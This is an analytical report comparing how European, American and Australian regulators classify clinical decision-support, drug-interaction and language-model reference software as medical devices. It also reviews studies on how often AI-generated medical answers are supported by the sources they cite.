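In November 2014, the French government issued a decree requiring a separate national certificate for all software that helped doctors prescribe. Besides meeting safety requirements, the software had to display prices, allow doctors to prescribe by a drug's non-proprietary name, carry no advertising, and disclose who had developed and paid for it.

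Snitem and Philips France asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul the decree. The Directive barred member states from obstructing the sale of devices that carried a CE mark, so it protected the software from France's demand for a second certificate only if the software was a device. In June 2016, the Conseil d'État asked the Court of Justice whether prescribing software was a medical device if at least one of its functions used a patient's data to detect contraindications, interactions and excessive doses, even though the software did not itself act on the body.

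The French government argued that the software was purely administrative and did not make prescribing decisions, according to Arnold & Porter's *Advocate General Endorses MEDDEV Guidance on Classification of Software Programmes* (2017). Advocate General Campos Sánchez-Bordona, who advised the Court, disagreed in June 2017. He reasoned that interpreting data to help doctors prescribe properly was enough to give the program a medical purpose. He also concluded that the CE mark created a presumption in the maker's favour, which France had not rebutted.

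In its *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017*, the Court of Justice agreed with his conclusion and examined two conditions in the Directive's definition of a device.

The first condition was that the maker must intend a specifically medical purpose, so use in a hospital does not by itself make software a device. The Court found such a purpose in software that cross-checks a patient's data against the drugs the doctor is considering and automatically produces an analysis. It found no such purpose in software that only stores patient data, names the generic version of a drug, or displays the contraindications listed in the drug manufacturer's instructions.

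The second condition concerned how a device acts. The Court found that the definition did not require direct action in or on the body. EU legislators had amended the Directive in 2007 to cover software with a medical purpose, and a requirement of direct action would have excluded much of that software.

The Court therefore ruled that the software function that used patient data was a medical device. The Advocate General had classified the program as a whole, but the Court classified each function separately and required a CE mark only for the parts that met the definition. France could not demand a further certificate for those parts. On 12 July 2018, the Conseil d'État annulled the decree to that extent, with immediate effect, as Minssen and colleagues report.

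The Court's contrast between software that displays contraindications and software that checks them against a patient matters most for reference tools. Both can use the same list and differ only in whether the doctor or the program compares it with the patient. The Court treated the software as a device only when the program makes the comparison.

Minssen and colleagues argue that the Court turned the European Commission's guidelines into binding case law by including them in its findings. Those guidelines, which preceded the MDCG's, described device software as creating or modifying medical information about a particular patient. This argument goes further than the judgment requires. The Court cited the guidelines to confirm a reading it had already drawn from the Directive. Because the program in the case plainly used patient data, the Court did not have to decide a borderline case, such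 as a literature tool that answers questions about a patient. It was also applying the old Directive, although Minssen and colleagues consider that Directive's definition well aligned with the Regulation's.

### One drug-interaction checker under three regimes

Suppose a company sells a drug-interaction checker for hospital record systems. When a doctor orders a drug, the checker compares it with the patient's other medicines, allergies and diagnoses. If it finds a published interaction, it shows a warning with a link to the source. It follows fixed rules and uses no machine learning.

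In the United States, this checker is not a device as long as the doctor can review the basis of each warning. To allow this, the FDA wants the maker to link each warning to a trusted, up-to-date source. In Australia, the checker is an exempt device, like the TGA's intensive-care tool that flags possible interactions. In the EU, it is a device with no exemption. According to G_NIUS's *Category C8*, a French government page on digital health products, prescribing software that identifies interactions must carry a CE mark.

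Small changes to the checker alter the outcome in some places and not in others:

| Version of the checker | United States | Australia | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor types two drug names and reads about known interactions | Not a device | Probably not a device | Probably not a device |
| The program checks a new order against the patient's record, using fixed rules and published sources | Not a device | Device, but exempt | Device |
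| A machine-learning model decides which warnings the doctor sees | Not a device only if the doctor can review the basis | Device that needs an entry in the register | Device |

The two "probably" entries are inferences, the European one from the Court's example of software that only displays a manufacturer's contraindications, and the Australian one from the TGA's example of a keyword search. In Australia, a severity rating beside each pair of drugs might count as a priority, which would make the look-up a device.

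The European risk class is less clear than the device status. *Clinical Decision Support and New Regulatory Frameworks for Medical Devices*, a viewpoint paper by researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, places interaction checkers in Class IIa at least, because a missed interaction can cause serious harm or death. Makers of Class I devices can certify their own products, but devices in Class IIa or higher need certification from a *notified body*, an independent organisation that assesses devices before sale.

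Some companies describe their products differently. Synapse Medicine, a French company, labels its interaction module a Class I device. Seegnal lists its patient-specific prescribing software as a CE Class 1 device in Europe and a non-regulated device in the United States. The Class I labels may reflect transitional rules that let older products stay on sale under their previous class. Seegnal's two labels show that the difference between European and US rules already affects products on the market.

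The Brussels researchers point out that interaction checkers often produce so many warnings that doctors stop paying attention and override them. A checker that also considers laboratory values and other illnesses would be more useful because it could leave out warnings that do not matter for a particular patient. But the more complex the calculation, the harder it is for a maker in the United States to show that doctors can review it, and an Australian maker that uses machine learning loses the exemption.

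The researchers expect Europe's stricter treatment to lead to less innovation there than in the United States. When they wrote, only 23 notified bodies in 11 countries were assessing devices of every kind. They don't support this prediction with data on how many products makers have abandoned or delayed.

### Should contextualisation move the line?

The European approach rests on an argument that can be set out in steps:

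1. General medical information does not settle what to do for a particular patient. Somebody has to decide which facts matter and whether the source applies.
2. Software that makes this decision can get it wrong even when its sources are right.
3. A clinician who did not make the decision is less likely to notice the mistake.
4. Device rules, such as evidence before sale and reports of harm afterwards, can catch mistakes of this kind.
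5. Therefore, software that applies information to a patient should face device rules, and software that leaves this to the clinician should not.

Somebody clearly has to apply general information to the patient, and the TGA gives much the same reason for excluding digitised reference works from regulation. But the clinician can share this task with software. When a search engine ranks one guideline above another, that ranking is already part of the judgment about relevance.

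Software can also go wrong when its sources are sound. A checker might miss an interaction because the record lists a drug under a name the program does not recognise. However, doctors make mistakes at the same point, and hospitals install checkers because doctors cannot remember every interaction. Showing that software adds risk would require comparing it with a doctor working unaided.

American and European regulators disagree mostly about whether clinicians will notice the software's mistakes. When a program warns against a beta-blocker because the patient has asthma, the doctor can confirm the reason in seconds. A treatment plan drawn from the whole record may take much longer to verify. Under American law, whether software is a device therefore depends partly on whether the professional can review the basis for its recommendations, while under European law it does not. People who expect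 doctors to check whatever they can will prefer the American approach, and those who expect doctors to accept a plausible suggestion even with the reasons on the screen will prefer the European one.

Device rules can probably catch many of the mistakes, since a maker can test a checker on thousands of past prescriptions before selling it. But if the rules discourage makers from using more patient data, doctors will keep receiving warnings that do not apply to their patients.

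The argument gives regulators a good reason to examine software that applies information to a patient, but it does not show that a simple matched rule needs the same oversight as advice based on the patient's whole record. Australia's exemption allows for that difference, while the European system can reflect it only through the risk class.

### A clinician types a whole case into a search box

Suppose a doctor types a question into a medical search tool: "70-year-old woman, atrial fibrillation, poor kidney function, recent stomach bleed. Which anticoagulant, and what dose?" The tool isn't connected to any patient's record, so its maker might say that it handles no patient data and must be a reference tool.

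That defence fails in Europe, because the MDCG counts anything a user types or dictates as input data. The tool's status depends on how it uses those facts. If it returns a list of articles on anticoagulants and kidney disease, it supplies scientific literature, which the MDCG excludes as long as the search counts as simple. If it names a drug and adjusts the dose for the woman's kidneys, it provides what the MDCG describes as decision support. The maker could still reply that it intends the tool only for searching the literature, but that would be hard to sustain if its advertisements showed doctors asking about their patients.

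In the United States, entering a patient's details makes little difference to a tool's regulatory status. The FDA accepts software that matches those details to published studies, so the tool's status depends on the other criteria, including whether it gives options or a single instruction. In Australia, a tool that lists references could remain exempt, but one that adjusts a dose would be customising the treatment and would lose the exemption.

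A list of possible diagnoses ranked by fit is harder to classify in Australia. The TGA allows a symptom search that sets no priorities, but every search tool has to show its results in some order. The TGA's example doesn't make clear whether ordering results by relevance counts as setting priorities.

The TGA's management-plan tool has access to the patient's record but is not a device, because it draws no conclusions from the record. The search box may work out a treatment for one patient even without that access. A company therefore does not show that its product is a reference tool by advertising it as separate from patient records.

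The typed case also shows a weakness in the idea of a generic answer. "Women over 65 with atrial fibrillation and poor kidney function" could be a heading in a guideline or a description of the patient in the room. A publisher could in principle write a separate page for every combination of age, kidney function and bleeding history. Each page would be generic, but a program that chose the right one for the doctor would give an answer as specific as newly written advice. By the reasoning in *Snitem*, it should matter whether the doctor or the program made the match, but a reader cannot tell which from the wording of the answer.

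### A reader misapplies a generic answer

Suppose a doctor looks up the usual adult dose of a drug that the kidneys remove from the body. The page is correct, but the doctor prescribes that dose to a patient with kidney failure, and the overdose harms the patient. None of the three regimes would treat the page as a device, although the harm is the same as if a program had recommended the wrong dose.

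The usual defence of this result is that the page contained no error, so the doctor made the mistake, as with a printed book. Accuracy tests would have found nothing to correct, and a regulator could at most have asked for a more prominent warning about kidney disease.

But a tool that read the patient's kidney function could have prevented the overdose. In Europe, adding this feature to a dosing page turns the page into a device, so makers have a reason to leave the feature out. The Court's distinction in *Snitem* creates the same incentive. A company can display a list of contraindications without a CE mark but needs one to check the list against the patient, even though that check makes patients safer.

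The best reason for holding the checker to a higher standard is that doctors may assume a prescription is safe if the checker gives no warning, whereas they know that nobody has compared a dosing page with the patient. The FDA calls it an error of omission when a person fails to act because an automated system did not prompt them. A checker that prevents many overdoses can still cause some this way, and its maker can find out how often only by testing it on patients' data.

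## The kind of patient data the tool reads

In the United States and Australia, the form of the patient data that software reads can determine how the law treats the software, whatever advice it gives. In the United States, for example, a program that reads a potassium level from a patient's record may fall outside device regulation, but a program that calculates the level from a chemical reaction in a test instrument cannot.

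The FDA's reason is mostly historical. It has long regulated software that analyses scans and signals, and the first criterion of the Cures Act kept that software under its regulation. The agency treats the first two criteria as a pair, with the first describing the data that devices take in and the second the data that unregulated decision support takes in.

There is also a practical reason, though the FDA does not put it this way. A scan or heart tracing means little until somebody interprets it. A radiologist's report already contains that interpretation, but software that starts from the scan has to make its own, and a mistake there affects everything that follows.

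### What counts as an image, a signal or information

The FDA defines four terms:

- A *medical image* is one that a medical imaging system produces, such as an X-ray or ultrasound scan, or one that somebody takes for a medical purpose, such as a photograph of a skin lesion. An image taken for another reason also counts once software analyses it for a medical purpose.
- A *signal* is a reading that typically requires a laboratory test device or a system that measures something in, on or outside the body for a medical purpose. Examples are the electrical activity that heart sensors pick up and the light that a blood test gives off.
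- A *pattern* is a set of multiple, sequential or repeated measurements. Readings taken at separate moments, such as blood pressure at routine appointments, generally do not form one.
- *Medical information about a patient* is the kind of information that clinicians use in caring for the patient and could discuss with each other or with the patient. It includes symptoms, age, discharge summaries and certain test results.

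The FDA also interprets "analyse" broadly. Software fails the first criterion if it enhances or measures an image, or if it assesses what an image, signal or pattern means for the patient.

In Australia, decision-support software loses its exemption if the maker intends it to "directly process or analyse" a medical image or a signal from another medical device, including a laboratory test device. The TGA says this means interpreting the device's data to generate a result, an image or other diagnostic information. Software that only retrieves or displays such data from an electronic record may be exempt, unless it displays the data to monitor the patient.

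The TGA's list of signals includes heart rate, blood pressure and blood glucose, and it doesn't distinguish between one reading and many. Applied strictly, the list would deny the exemption to software that interprets a single blood pressure reading, which the FDA treats as ordinary medical information. The TGA's examples are more lenient. The TGA exempts an intensive-care tool that flags abnormal laboratory results, which is hard to do without interpreting them. It finds that the tool processes no signals, presumably because the laboratory has already turned the signal into a result.

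### The FDA's paired examples

The FDA recognises a continuum from a single sample to continuous sampling, and it uses examples to show where data change category. The table compares some of these examples.

| Subject | Medical information | Image, signal or pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Blood glucose | One laboratory result | Readings from a continuous monitor |
| Scans | The radiologist's written report | The scan itself |
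| Heart rhythm | A report on which a clinician has noted an abnormal rhythm | Five successive intervals between heartbeats |
| Heart rate and blood oxygen | Daily readings | Hourly readings |
| Blood tests in hospital | Daily results of a routine panel | Repeated troponin results over 24 hours |
| Genes | A named mutation from an authorised test | A sequencer's file of the patient's variants |

A program that reads a patient's laboratory results and pre-diabetes diagnosis, then lists possible next steps such as more frequent appointments, can stay outside device regulation. A program that checks a continuous glucose monitor's output every 30 minutes and notifies the clinician of low blood sugar is a device.

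The FDA's radiology examples have the same output but different inputs. In the first, software analyses a radiologist's findings, drafts a summary and proposes a specific diagnosis from clinical guidelines. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against this software, but this policy does not cover software that also analyses the scan to produce the findings. Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* quotes Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, who said the FDA would have regulated the text-only version under its 2022 guidance. He thinks the change "opens the door for many LLM use cases", while tools that read images directly remain regulated as before.

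The heartbeat examples involve a Holter monitor, a heart recorder that a patient wears. One program uses five successive intervals between heartbeats to diagnose atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Another uses the same five intervals only to flag a possible irregularity and recommend further tests. Both are devices, because the measurements follow each other so closely that the FDA considers them a pattern. Both would still be devices if the numbers were copied into the patient's record. But if a clinician has already diagnosed atrial fibrillation from the Holter report, software can use that diagnosis to rank treatment options and still meet the first two criteria.

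The FDA classifies two other programs differently because of what they do with patient data. A program for patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition, uses age and average daily steps to list follow-up options such as a breathing test. The FDA places it outside device regulation, provided that the clinician can review the basis for the list. A program for heart failure uses daily heart rate, blood oxygen and blood pressure to predict admission to hospital, and it is a device. The FDA considers these daily readings medical information, and as Faruq and Deoras confirm, the program fails only the third and fourth criteria, because it gives a specific output and supports an urgent decision. Collecting different data would not change its status, but a version that used the same readings to list non-urgent follow-up options might pass.

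### Do the examples follow one principle?

Most of the examples fit the idea that a person or an authorised device should interpret the raw data before unregulated software uses them. This explains why a laboratory result, a radiologist's report and a named mutation are acceptable. The FDA also accepts summary information from legally marketed image-reading software, such as the number of marks it placed on a scan.

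The need for interpretation does not explain the hourly readings or the troponin example. A blood oxygen level of 94% needs no more interpretation when it is measured hourly than when it is measured daily. Troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. A single result would ordinarily count as medical information, but several results over 24 hours become a pattern when software uses them to estimate the size of a heart attack.

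Frequency explains those cases, but it doesn't explain why reading a single scan is enough to make software a device. The FDA is therefore applying two tests under one criterion, asking whether anybody has interpreted the data and how closely spaced the measurements are. It gives no figure for the spacing. Its examples put daily vital signs on one side and hourly ones on the other, so if a tool reads vital signs recorded every four hours, as they are on many hospital wards, its maker has to guess which side it falls on.

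The step count does not fit either test neatly because it comes from a sensor that takes repeated measurements. An ordinary activity tracker is not a medical device, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the FDA treats the sound of a cough as a signal even though any microphone can record one. Averaging may matter because it reduces thousands of movements to one number that a doctor can discuss with the patient.

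Both tests can be difficult to apply to a new kind of data. At a public event in March 2026, Faruq and Deoras took a question about software that would analyse a short voice recording and make recommendations about mental illness. A peer-reviewed clinical study had validated the recommendations. Deoras replied that the software would probably fail the first criterion, because it analyses a signal or pattern, and the second, because a voice recording is not medical information.

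### Accepted sources and genetic data

The second criterion also limits how novel the data can be. In 2022, the FDA interpreted medical information about a patient as the kind that clinicians commonly discuss. According to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a briefing by the law firm Cooley, the 2026 guidance widened this to include other information relevant to the patient and supported by "well-understood and accepted sources."

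The FDA says such sources reflect knowledge that is widely recognised in the medical or scientific community and supported by scientific evidence. They include peer-reviewed literature, clinical guidelines, textbooks and reference material from government agencies or professional organisations. The agency does not specify how many studies a finding needs to be widely accepted.

One of its examples shows how software can fail this condition. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for a hormone linked to heart strain. A second version also uses genetic variants whose relevance to the prediction nobody has established. That version fails the first two criteria, so it remains a device.

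Software can use some genetic data without being regulated as a device. For example, a clinician can enter the result of an authorised test for mutations in EGFR, a gene that affects the treatment of some lung cancers, and the software can list the approved drugs for that result. This holds if the patient has the cancer for which the test was validated. Software that makes similar recommendations from a sequencer's variant file is a device, even though all the drugs it recommends have FDA approval. The file may contain the same EGFR mutation, but the software has to find it among the patient's other variants.

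Whether data are accepted also depends on the use. In an example about predicting survival after a lung transplant, the FDA objects to data that are not well understood and accepted "for the stated clinical use". Evidence that a gene predicts the response to a cancer drug would therefore not justify using that gene to predict heart disease.

The condition is strictest for machine learning, which can find predictors that no doctor has thought to look for. If a model found that some overlooked item in patients' records predicts kidney failure, the maker could not rely on the exception until published research supported the finding, even if the model's predictions were excellent. That restriction seems reasonable, because a doctor cannot judge a recommendation based on an unfamiliar predictor without some independent evidence about it. The maker can supply that evidence through device review.

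### Europe's different use of input data

Under the European Commission's five-step flowchart, whether software is a medical device depends on what it does with data, not on the type of data. The MDCG counts typed text, ordinary photographs, medical scans and heart tracings all as input data. A system that only stores and displays pathology images is not a device, but it becomes one if it processes the images to help with diagnosis.

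Software that reads only text, with no images or signals, can still fall into a higher risk class. One of the MDCG's examples is a program that scores depression from entered symptoms such as mood and anxiety. It belongs in Class IIb, the second-highest class, because depression is a serious condition and the program provides a diagnosis.

The source of the data matters only once software qualifies as a device, when it helps decide which of two EU regulations applies. Software that relies solely on laboratory tests comes under the regulation for *in vitro diagnostic* devices, which examine samples such as blood. If the software also uses other data, the maker must decide which source contributes most to the result. For example, a program that estimates the risk of Down's syndrome from blood markers and an ultrasound measurement comes under the laboratory regulation, because the blood markers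 contribute most to the estimate. A program that predicts deterioration mainly from heart rate, breathing and blood pressure comes under the general Medical Device Regulation, even if the hospital adds laboratory results.

### A photograph of a rash

Suppose a company sells doctors a language-model assistant that accepts photographs as well as text. A doctor uploads a picture of a ring-shaped rash and asks for the likely causes. The assistant lists five, with the most likely first.

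In the United States, analysing the photograph makes this function a device. One FDA example is software that ranks possible diagnoses from the appearance of an abnormality in an image. The ranked list would be acceptable under the third criterion, but the software fails the first two. The same is true if the patient took the picture for a non-medical reason, because the FDA's definition of a medical image includes such pictures once software analyses them for a medical purpose.

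Now suppose the doctor types "itchy, ring-shaped red patch with a scaly edge, three weeks" for the same patient, and the same model returns the same list. Symptoms are medical information, so this function can fall outside regulation if the doctor can review the basis for the list.

Australia and Europe each treat the two versions the same way. The TGA counts photographs as medical images, but it already refuses the exemption to AI-enabled decision support, so the assistant needs an entry in the register either way. In one of its examples, the TGA denies the exemption to an app that photographs and measures wounds, classifies the tissue and generates a care plan. It does so because the app diagnoses and uses opaque machine learning, and it does not list the photographs as a reason. In Europe, both versions are devices because they suggest diagnoses for an individual patient.

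An American company could avoid the problem by switching off uploads. This is much more reliable than the written instructions that Weissman and colleagues tested, since a model cannot analyse a picture it never receives. It would not work as well to have one function describe the photograph in words and a second suggest diagnoses from the description, because the FDA judges functions separately. The first function would be a device, since identifying abnormal structures in an image is already a form of analysis.

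The company cannot stop a doctor from asking a general chatbot to describe a photo of a rash and pasting the description into the assistant. The assistant then receives only text, although no clinician or authorised device has interpreted the image. A photograph of a printed laboratory report is also hard to classify. It fits the literal definition of a medical image because somebody took it for a medical purpose, but reading "potassium 4.0" from a page involves no interpretation of the body. Treating it as a scan would make little sense, though the FDA's guidance does not address the case.

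### Sorting by input, for and against

A rule based on inputs is easy to apply. A developer knows from the start which file types the product will accept, and an official can check by trying to upload one. Neither has to predict whether doctors will read an explanation or how they will use the answer. Makers of software that analyses scans also know what the FDA expects, because the agency has reviewed such products for years.

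The type of input is a poor guide to how much harm a mistake could do. The assistant that suggests ringworm from a photograph is a device, while the FDA's program that ranks chemotherapy drugs from a patient's diagnosis and demographics may not be. Yet a doctor can more easily compare a list of skin conditions with the rash on the patient's arm than check a drug ranking against a database of clinical trials. Lotter similarly points out that software that works from radiology reports can still generate a wrong recommendation that the clinician fails to catch.

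Excluding photographs may also make the advice worse. If the doctor overlooks a feature of the rash, the typed description will omit it too, and the model can't take it into account. Makers could test whether language models do better with the photograph or with the doctor's words, but the American rule gives them a reason to remove the photograph without testing this.

Defenders of the rule can reply that many dangerous tools that read only text still count as devices under the other criteria. One of the FDA's examples is a tool that applies a scoring formula to a radiologist's report on a suspected stroke patient and indicates whether to start a specific drug. The tool meets the first two criteria but is still a device, because its output is specific and the decision is urgent.

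That reply addresses risky software that the input rule misses, but not low-risk software that it catches. A tool that reads a photograph of a mild rash fails the first criterion even if its suggestions are modest. The FDA's leniency towards software that gives one answer when only one is appropriate does not help such a tool, because it applies only to software that meets all the other criteria. The FDA cannot remove the first criterion, which is in the statute, but it could announce that it will not enforce device rules against low-risk software that reads photographs of things a doctor can see directly, as it already does for some low-risk wellness products. The case for keeping the rule is much stronger for scans and gene sequences, which a doctor often cannot interpret without help.

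## Finding existing text and generating new text

When a doctor types a description of a ring-shaped rash, software can show the page of a dermatology handbook on such rashes, or it can write its own paragraph about the likely causes. The first is *retrieval*, which means finding and showing text that already exists. The second is *generation*, which means composing new text, including summaries of retrieved sources. Electronic textbooks only retrieve, while many newer products for clinicians do both.

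### From exact search to synthesis

Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a pregnant patient should take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication that involves high blood pressure. Software can take over more or less of the reading:

1. *Exact search* finds documents that contain the words the doctor typed. It misses a page that calls the drug only "acetylsalicylic acid".
2. *Search by meaning* finds documents on the same subject even if they use different words.
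3. *Ranking* puts the results in order of likely usefulness.
4. *Extraction* copies a passage out of a document and shows it alone, such as the sentence that gives the dose.
5. *Summary* restates a document in fewer and different words.
6. *Synthesis* combines several documents into one answer, which may contain a conclusion that none of them states.

Search, ranking and extraction show the doctor only medical statements from existing sources, while summary and synthesis produce sentences that no author or editor has seen. Extracted text can still mislead, even though the line between extraction and summary seems a natural place to separate reference tools from other software. For example, an extracted sentence that recommends aspirin is accurate but misleading if the sentence before it limited the advice to women at high risk.

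The distinction between retrieval and generation is also separate from the distinction between ordinary software and AI. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a question-answering system in which a language model read short descriptions of medical guideline sections and picked the relevant ones. The model found the right section more often than a keyword method or a standard search by meaning, and it returned fewer sections. A language model can therefore retrieve text without writing any for the doctor. A simple program without AI can also generate a sentence, for example by inserting a patient's potassium level into a template.

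### How retrieval-augmented generation works

A language model on its own answers from patterns it learned in training, so it cannot reliably identify the source of a statement. *Retrieval-augmented generation* first searches a collection of trusted documents and then has the model write its answer from the results. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes the most common form of this method, which the table breaks into steps.

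| Step | What the software does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Divide | Cuts each document into short passages | A recommendation and its exceptions end up in different passages |
| Index | Turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers | An adult dose and a child's dose look almost the same |
| Retrieve | Turns the question into numbers too, and fetches the passages with the closest match | The right passage is missing, or an outdated one takes its place |
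| Write | Gives the question and the passages to a language model, which composes an answer | The model drops a condition, turns "may" into "should", or adds a detail from its training |
| Cite | Attaches a source to each statement | The source exists but does not support the statement |

Dividing, indexing and retrieving text can lose information or return the wrong information, but the model can invent information only when it generates text. Retrieval can improve the quality of medical answers, according to *Improving Reliability and Explainability*, but the answers may still contain *hallucinations*, false statements that contradict established knowledge.

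A poorly supported answer can have several causes. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) tested a system that answers questions from the records of patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. A reviewer compared each sampled answer with the documents the system had retrieved, whether or not it had cited them. The reviewer recorded a reasoning failure if the system had retrieved the relevant document but ignored or misread it, a retrieval failure if the document was in the record but the search had not returned it, and a true knowledge gap if the record did not contain the information.

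When a tool gives a wrong answer, its maker needs to know whether the search or the language model caused the error, because a better search engine will not help if the model misinterprets the retrieved text. The doctor usually sees only the finished answer. If the sources do not cover the question, the tool should report that, but a language model can instead generate a plausible answer from its training.

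### Three regulators on search and generated text

Europe does not regulate "simple search", which the MDCG defines as matching search criteria against the descriptive data attached to records, or as "the retrieval of information". On its own, that definition would cover almost any search engine. The 2025 revision narrows it by excluding any search that "contributes to achieving a medical purpose". One excluded example is software that searches using natural language processing, the techniques computers use to handle ordinary human language.

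This does not make every search by meaning a device. The example covers such searches only "where those actions contribute to achieving a medical purpose", and the same condition applies to an ordinary search feature in a user interface. A university library could let students search medical journals in everyday language without coming under the Regulation. The drawback is that the third of the five European steps now depends on the fifth, so a maker cannot show that its search is simple until it has settled the harder question of whether the software has a medical purpose.

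The MDCG has no separate category for generated text. Software that creates or modifies medical information may be a device if it does so for a medical purpose. A tool that summarises a drug trial for a lecture therefore falls outside the Regulation, while one that summarises the same trial to help choose a particular patient's treatment may fall within it.

The TGA refuses to exempt AI-enabled decision support, mainly because of concerns about transparency. This matters only for software that is already a medical device. A language model that describes published treatments for a disease, and has no purpose that makes it a device, does not need the exemption.

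It is less clear whether summarising can turn a tool into a device. The TGA's management-plan tool is not regulated, partly because it does not summarise the record, which suggests that a summary could have changed the result. Yet digital scribes may summarise consultations without becoming devices, while the exempt intensive-care tool, which compiles a summary report for clinicians, is a device. The difference is probably purpose, since the scribe documents a conversation and the intensive-care report supports decisions. A company whose software condenses patient records would still have trouble telling from these examples whether the software is a device.

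The FDA has no separate rule for generated text. Its 2026 guidance lists AI among the methods that a maker might need to describe to doctors, alongside expert panels and statistical modelling. Patient summaries, such as discharge papers, are among the outputs that satisfy the third criterion. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, a consultancy's commentary, concludes that the agency looks at a tool's purpose rather than how it works.

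A tool that generates text can still have trouble meeting the FDA's conditions on information. Apart from data about the patient, the second criterion covers studies, guidelines and similar information that has been independently verified as accurate, reliable and "not omitting material information". The FDA's example of software that drafts a radiology summary and proposes a diagnosis also loses its lenient treatment if the diagnosis rests on information that nobody can trace to accepted sources. A language model that adds a detail from its training creates this problem, because neither the doctor nor the maker can tell where the detail came from. A maker that relies on retrieval therefore has to keep the model to the retrieved passages.

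The condition on omissions applies to the information the software uses. The guidance does not directly address whether a generated summary must meet the same standard. If a second program used the summary to recommend treatment, the summary would be an input and the condition would clearly apply. A looser standard would be odd when the reader is a doctor, who may rely on the summary in the same way.

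### How often the cited source supports the answer

A list of sources can look reassuring without proving much. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions: whether the source exists, supports the specific claim, and suits the reader's situation. Most of the recent measurements concern the second question.

SourceCheckup, an early benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, used a language model to judge whether the web pages that other models cited supported their answers to medical questions. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, at least half of the responses lacked full support. *When fluency outpaces provenance* adds that models using retrieval also had this problem.

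Newer systems do not always do better. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) examines Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers that appear above search results. In September 2026, the researchers submitted 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a collection of realistic health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. Google returned an overview for 96.4% of them. The researchers used a classifier, a program trained to compare claims with documents, to check 12,175 statements from the overviews against the pages cited for them.

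The classifier judged that 47.1% of these statements had support. It was stricter than the human coders, so the researchers corrected for this and estimated the figure at 56.7%, with a plausible range of 45.3% to 68.6%. Factual claims with no citation made up 20.8% of all statements in the overviews. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, one overview said to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised.

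Overviews with no sources were more common for questions the researchers classed as high-risk (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%). This was partly because HealthBench questions can be long, and the difference shrank when the researchers looked only at short questions.

AI Overviews search the open web and serve the general public. Zhang and colleagues tested easier conditions that are closer to a clinical product. With a language model's help, they wrote 222 questions that could all be answered from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. They gave 14 models the same retrieved sections and told each model to support every clinical claim with an exact quotation. A program checked the quotations against the guidelines, and a language model then judged whether they supported every part of the claim. The table shows results for five of the models as shares of all their claims.

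| Model | Has a genuine quotation | Quotation fully supports the claim | Fully supported after adding passages the model had read |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

The larger models rarely misquoted, but their quotations often covered only part of the claim. Usually, the missing evidence was elsewhere in the sections the model had read. Claude Opus 5's low score in the middle column therefore mostly reflects quotations that were too short, not invented facts. Telling the models to quote evidence for every point of a claim improved most scores but did not close the gap.

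Results are worse for questions without an established answer. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) used unsolved biomedical research questions and checked 4,649 citations to real sources. Only 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it, and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. A second AI judge put the last figure at 10.6%.

A small, carefully chosen library seems to help. In *Evidence-Grounded Subspecialty Reasoning* (2026), a system for hormone specialists used a curated collection to answer 120 examination questions. A clinical reviewer who had not helped to build the system checked 60 answers and found every citation accurate, but a sample of 60 is too small to rule out an error rate of a few per cent. The reviewer also checked whether the evidence supported the chosen answer, which is easier than checking every sentence of a long response.

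These percentages also depend on how strict the judge is. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) compared the judgments of two physicians with those of GPT-5.5 on 300 cited claims. The physicians and GPT-5.5 agreed in 91.3% of cases and differed mostly over claims that required a small inference. In one example, the source text advised against a drug for patients with a kidney function score below 30, and the model being judged concluded that a patient with a score of 72 needed no dose adjustment. Physicians accepted 82% of such inferences and GPT-5.5 accepted 68%. The source doesn't strictly support this conclusion, because a drug that is unsafe below 30 may need a lower dose at some higher score. The inference also applies general text to one patient, which is the step that makes software a device in Europe.

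Evidence on the commercial tools that clinicians use is thinner. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) asked 149 American physicians to compare answers to real clinical questions without knowing which system had written them. The physicians preferred OpenEvidence, a specialised product, to three general models on both source quality and verifiability. In the main analysis, however, they saw the answers without citations, so they were judging how well sourced an answer seemed. They agreed on verifiability barely more often than chance would predict. OpenEvidence also conducted the survey, and only 1.8% of the physicians it contacted responded. No independent audit seems to have measured how often such products' citations support their claims.

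Good citations do not guarantee a good answer. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well an overview's sources supported it and how well it met the physicians' criteria. Overviews without any sources scored about as well as the others. The researchers suggest the model may answer mainly from its training, or write the answer first and then look for matching sources. In the endocrinology test, every citation the reviewer checked was accurate, but the answers matched the relevant guideline on 63 of 73 treatment questions.

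### Does generation matter in itself?

One argument for treating generated text more strictly is that nobody can review it in advance. Editors check a textbook entry before publication, and every reader sees the same words. A language model may answer the same question differently on different days, as the emergency tests on GPT-4 and Llama-3 showed, so its maker can test a sample of answers but can't approve every one.

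Others would say that generation matters only because the reader can no longer see the source. Doctors have long relied on review articles, in which one person summarises other people's research, and regulators treat those as literature. If a tool displays the original passage beside each sentence, the doctor can spot a dropped condition or an exaggerated recommendation. On this view, regulators should consider whether the sources are visible, regardless of who or what wrote the sentence.

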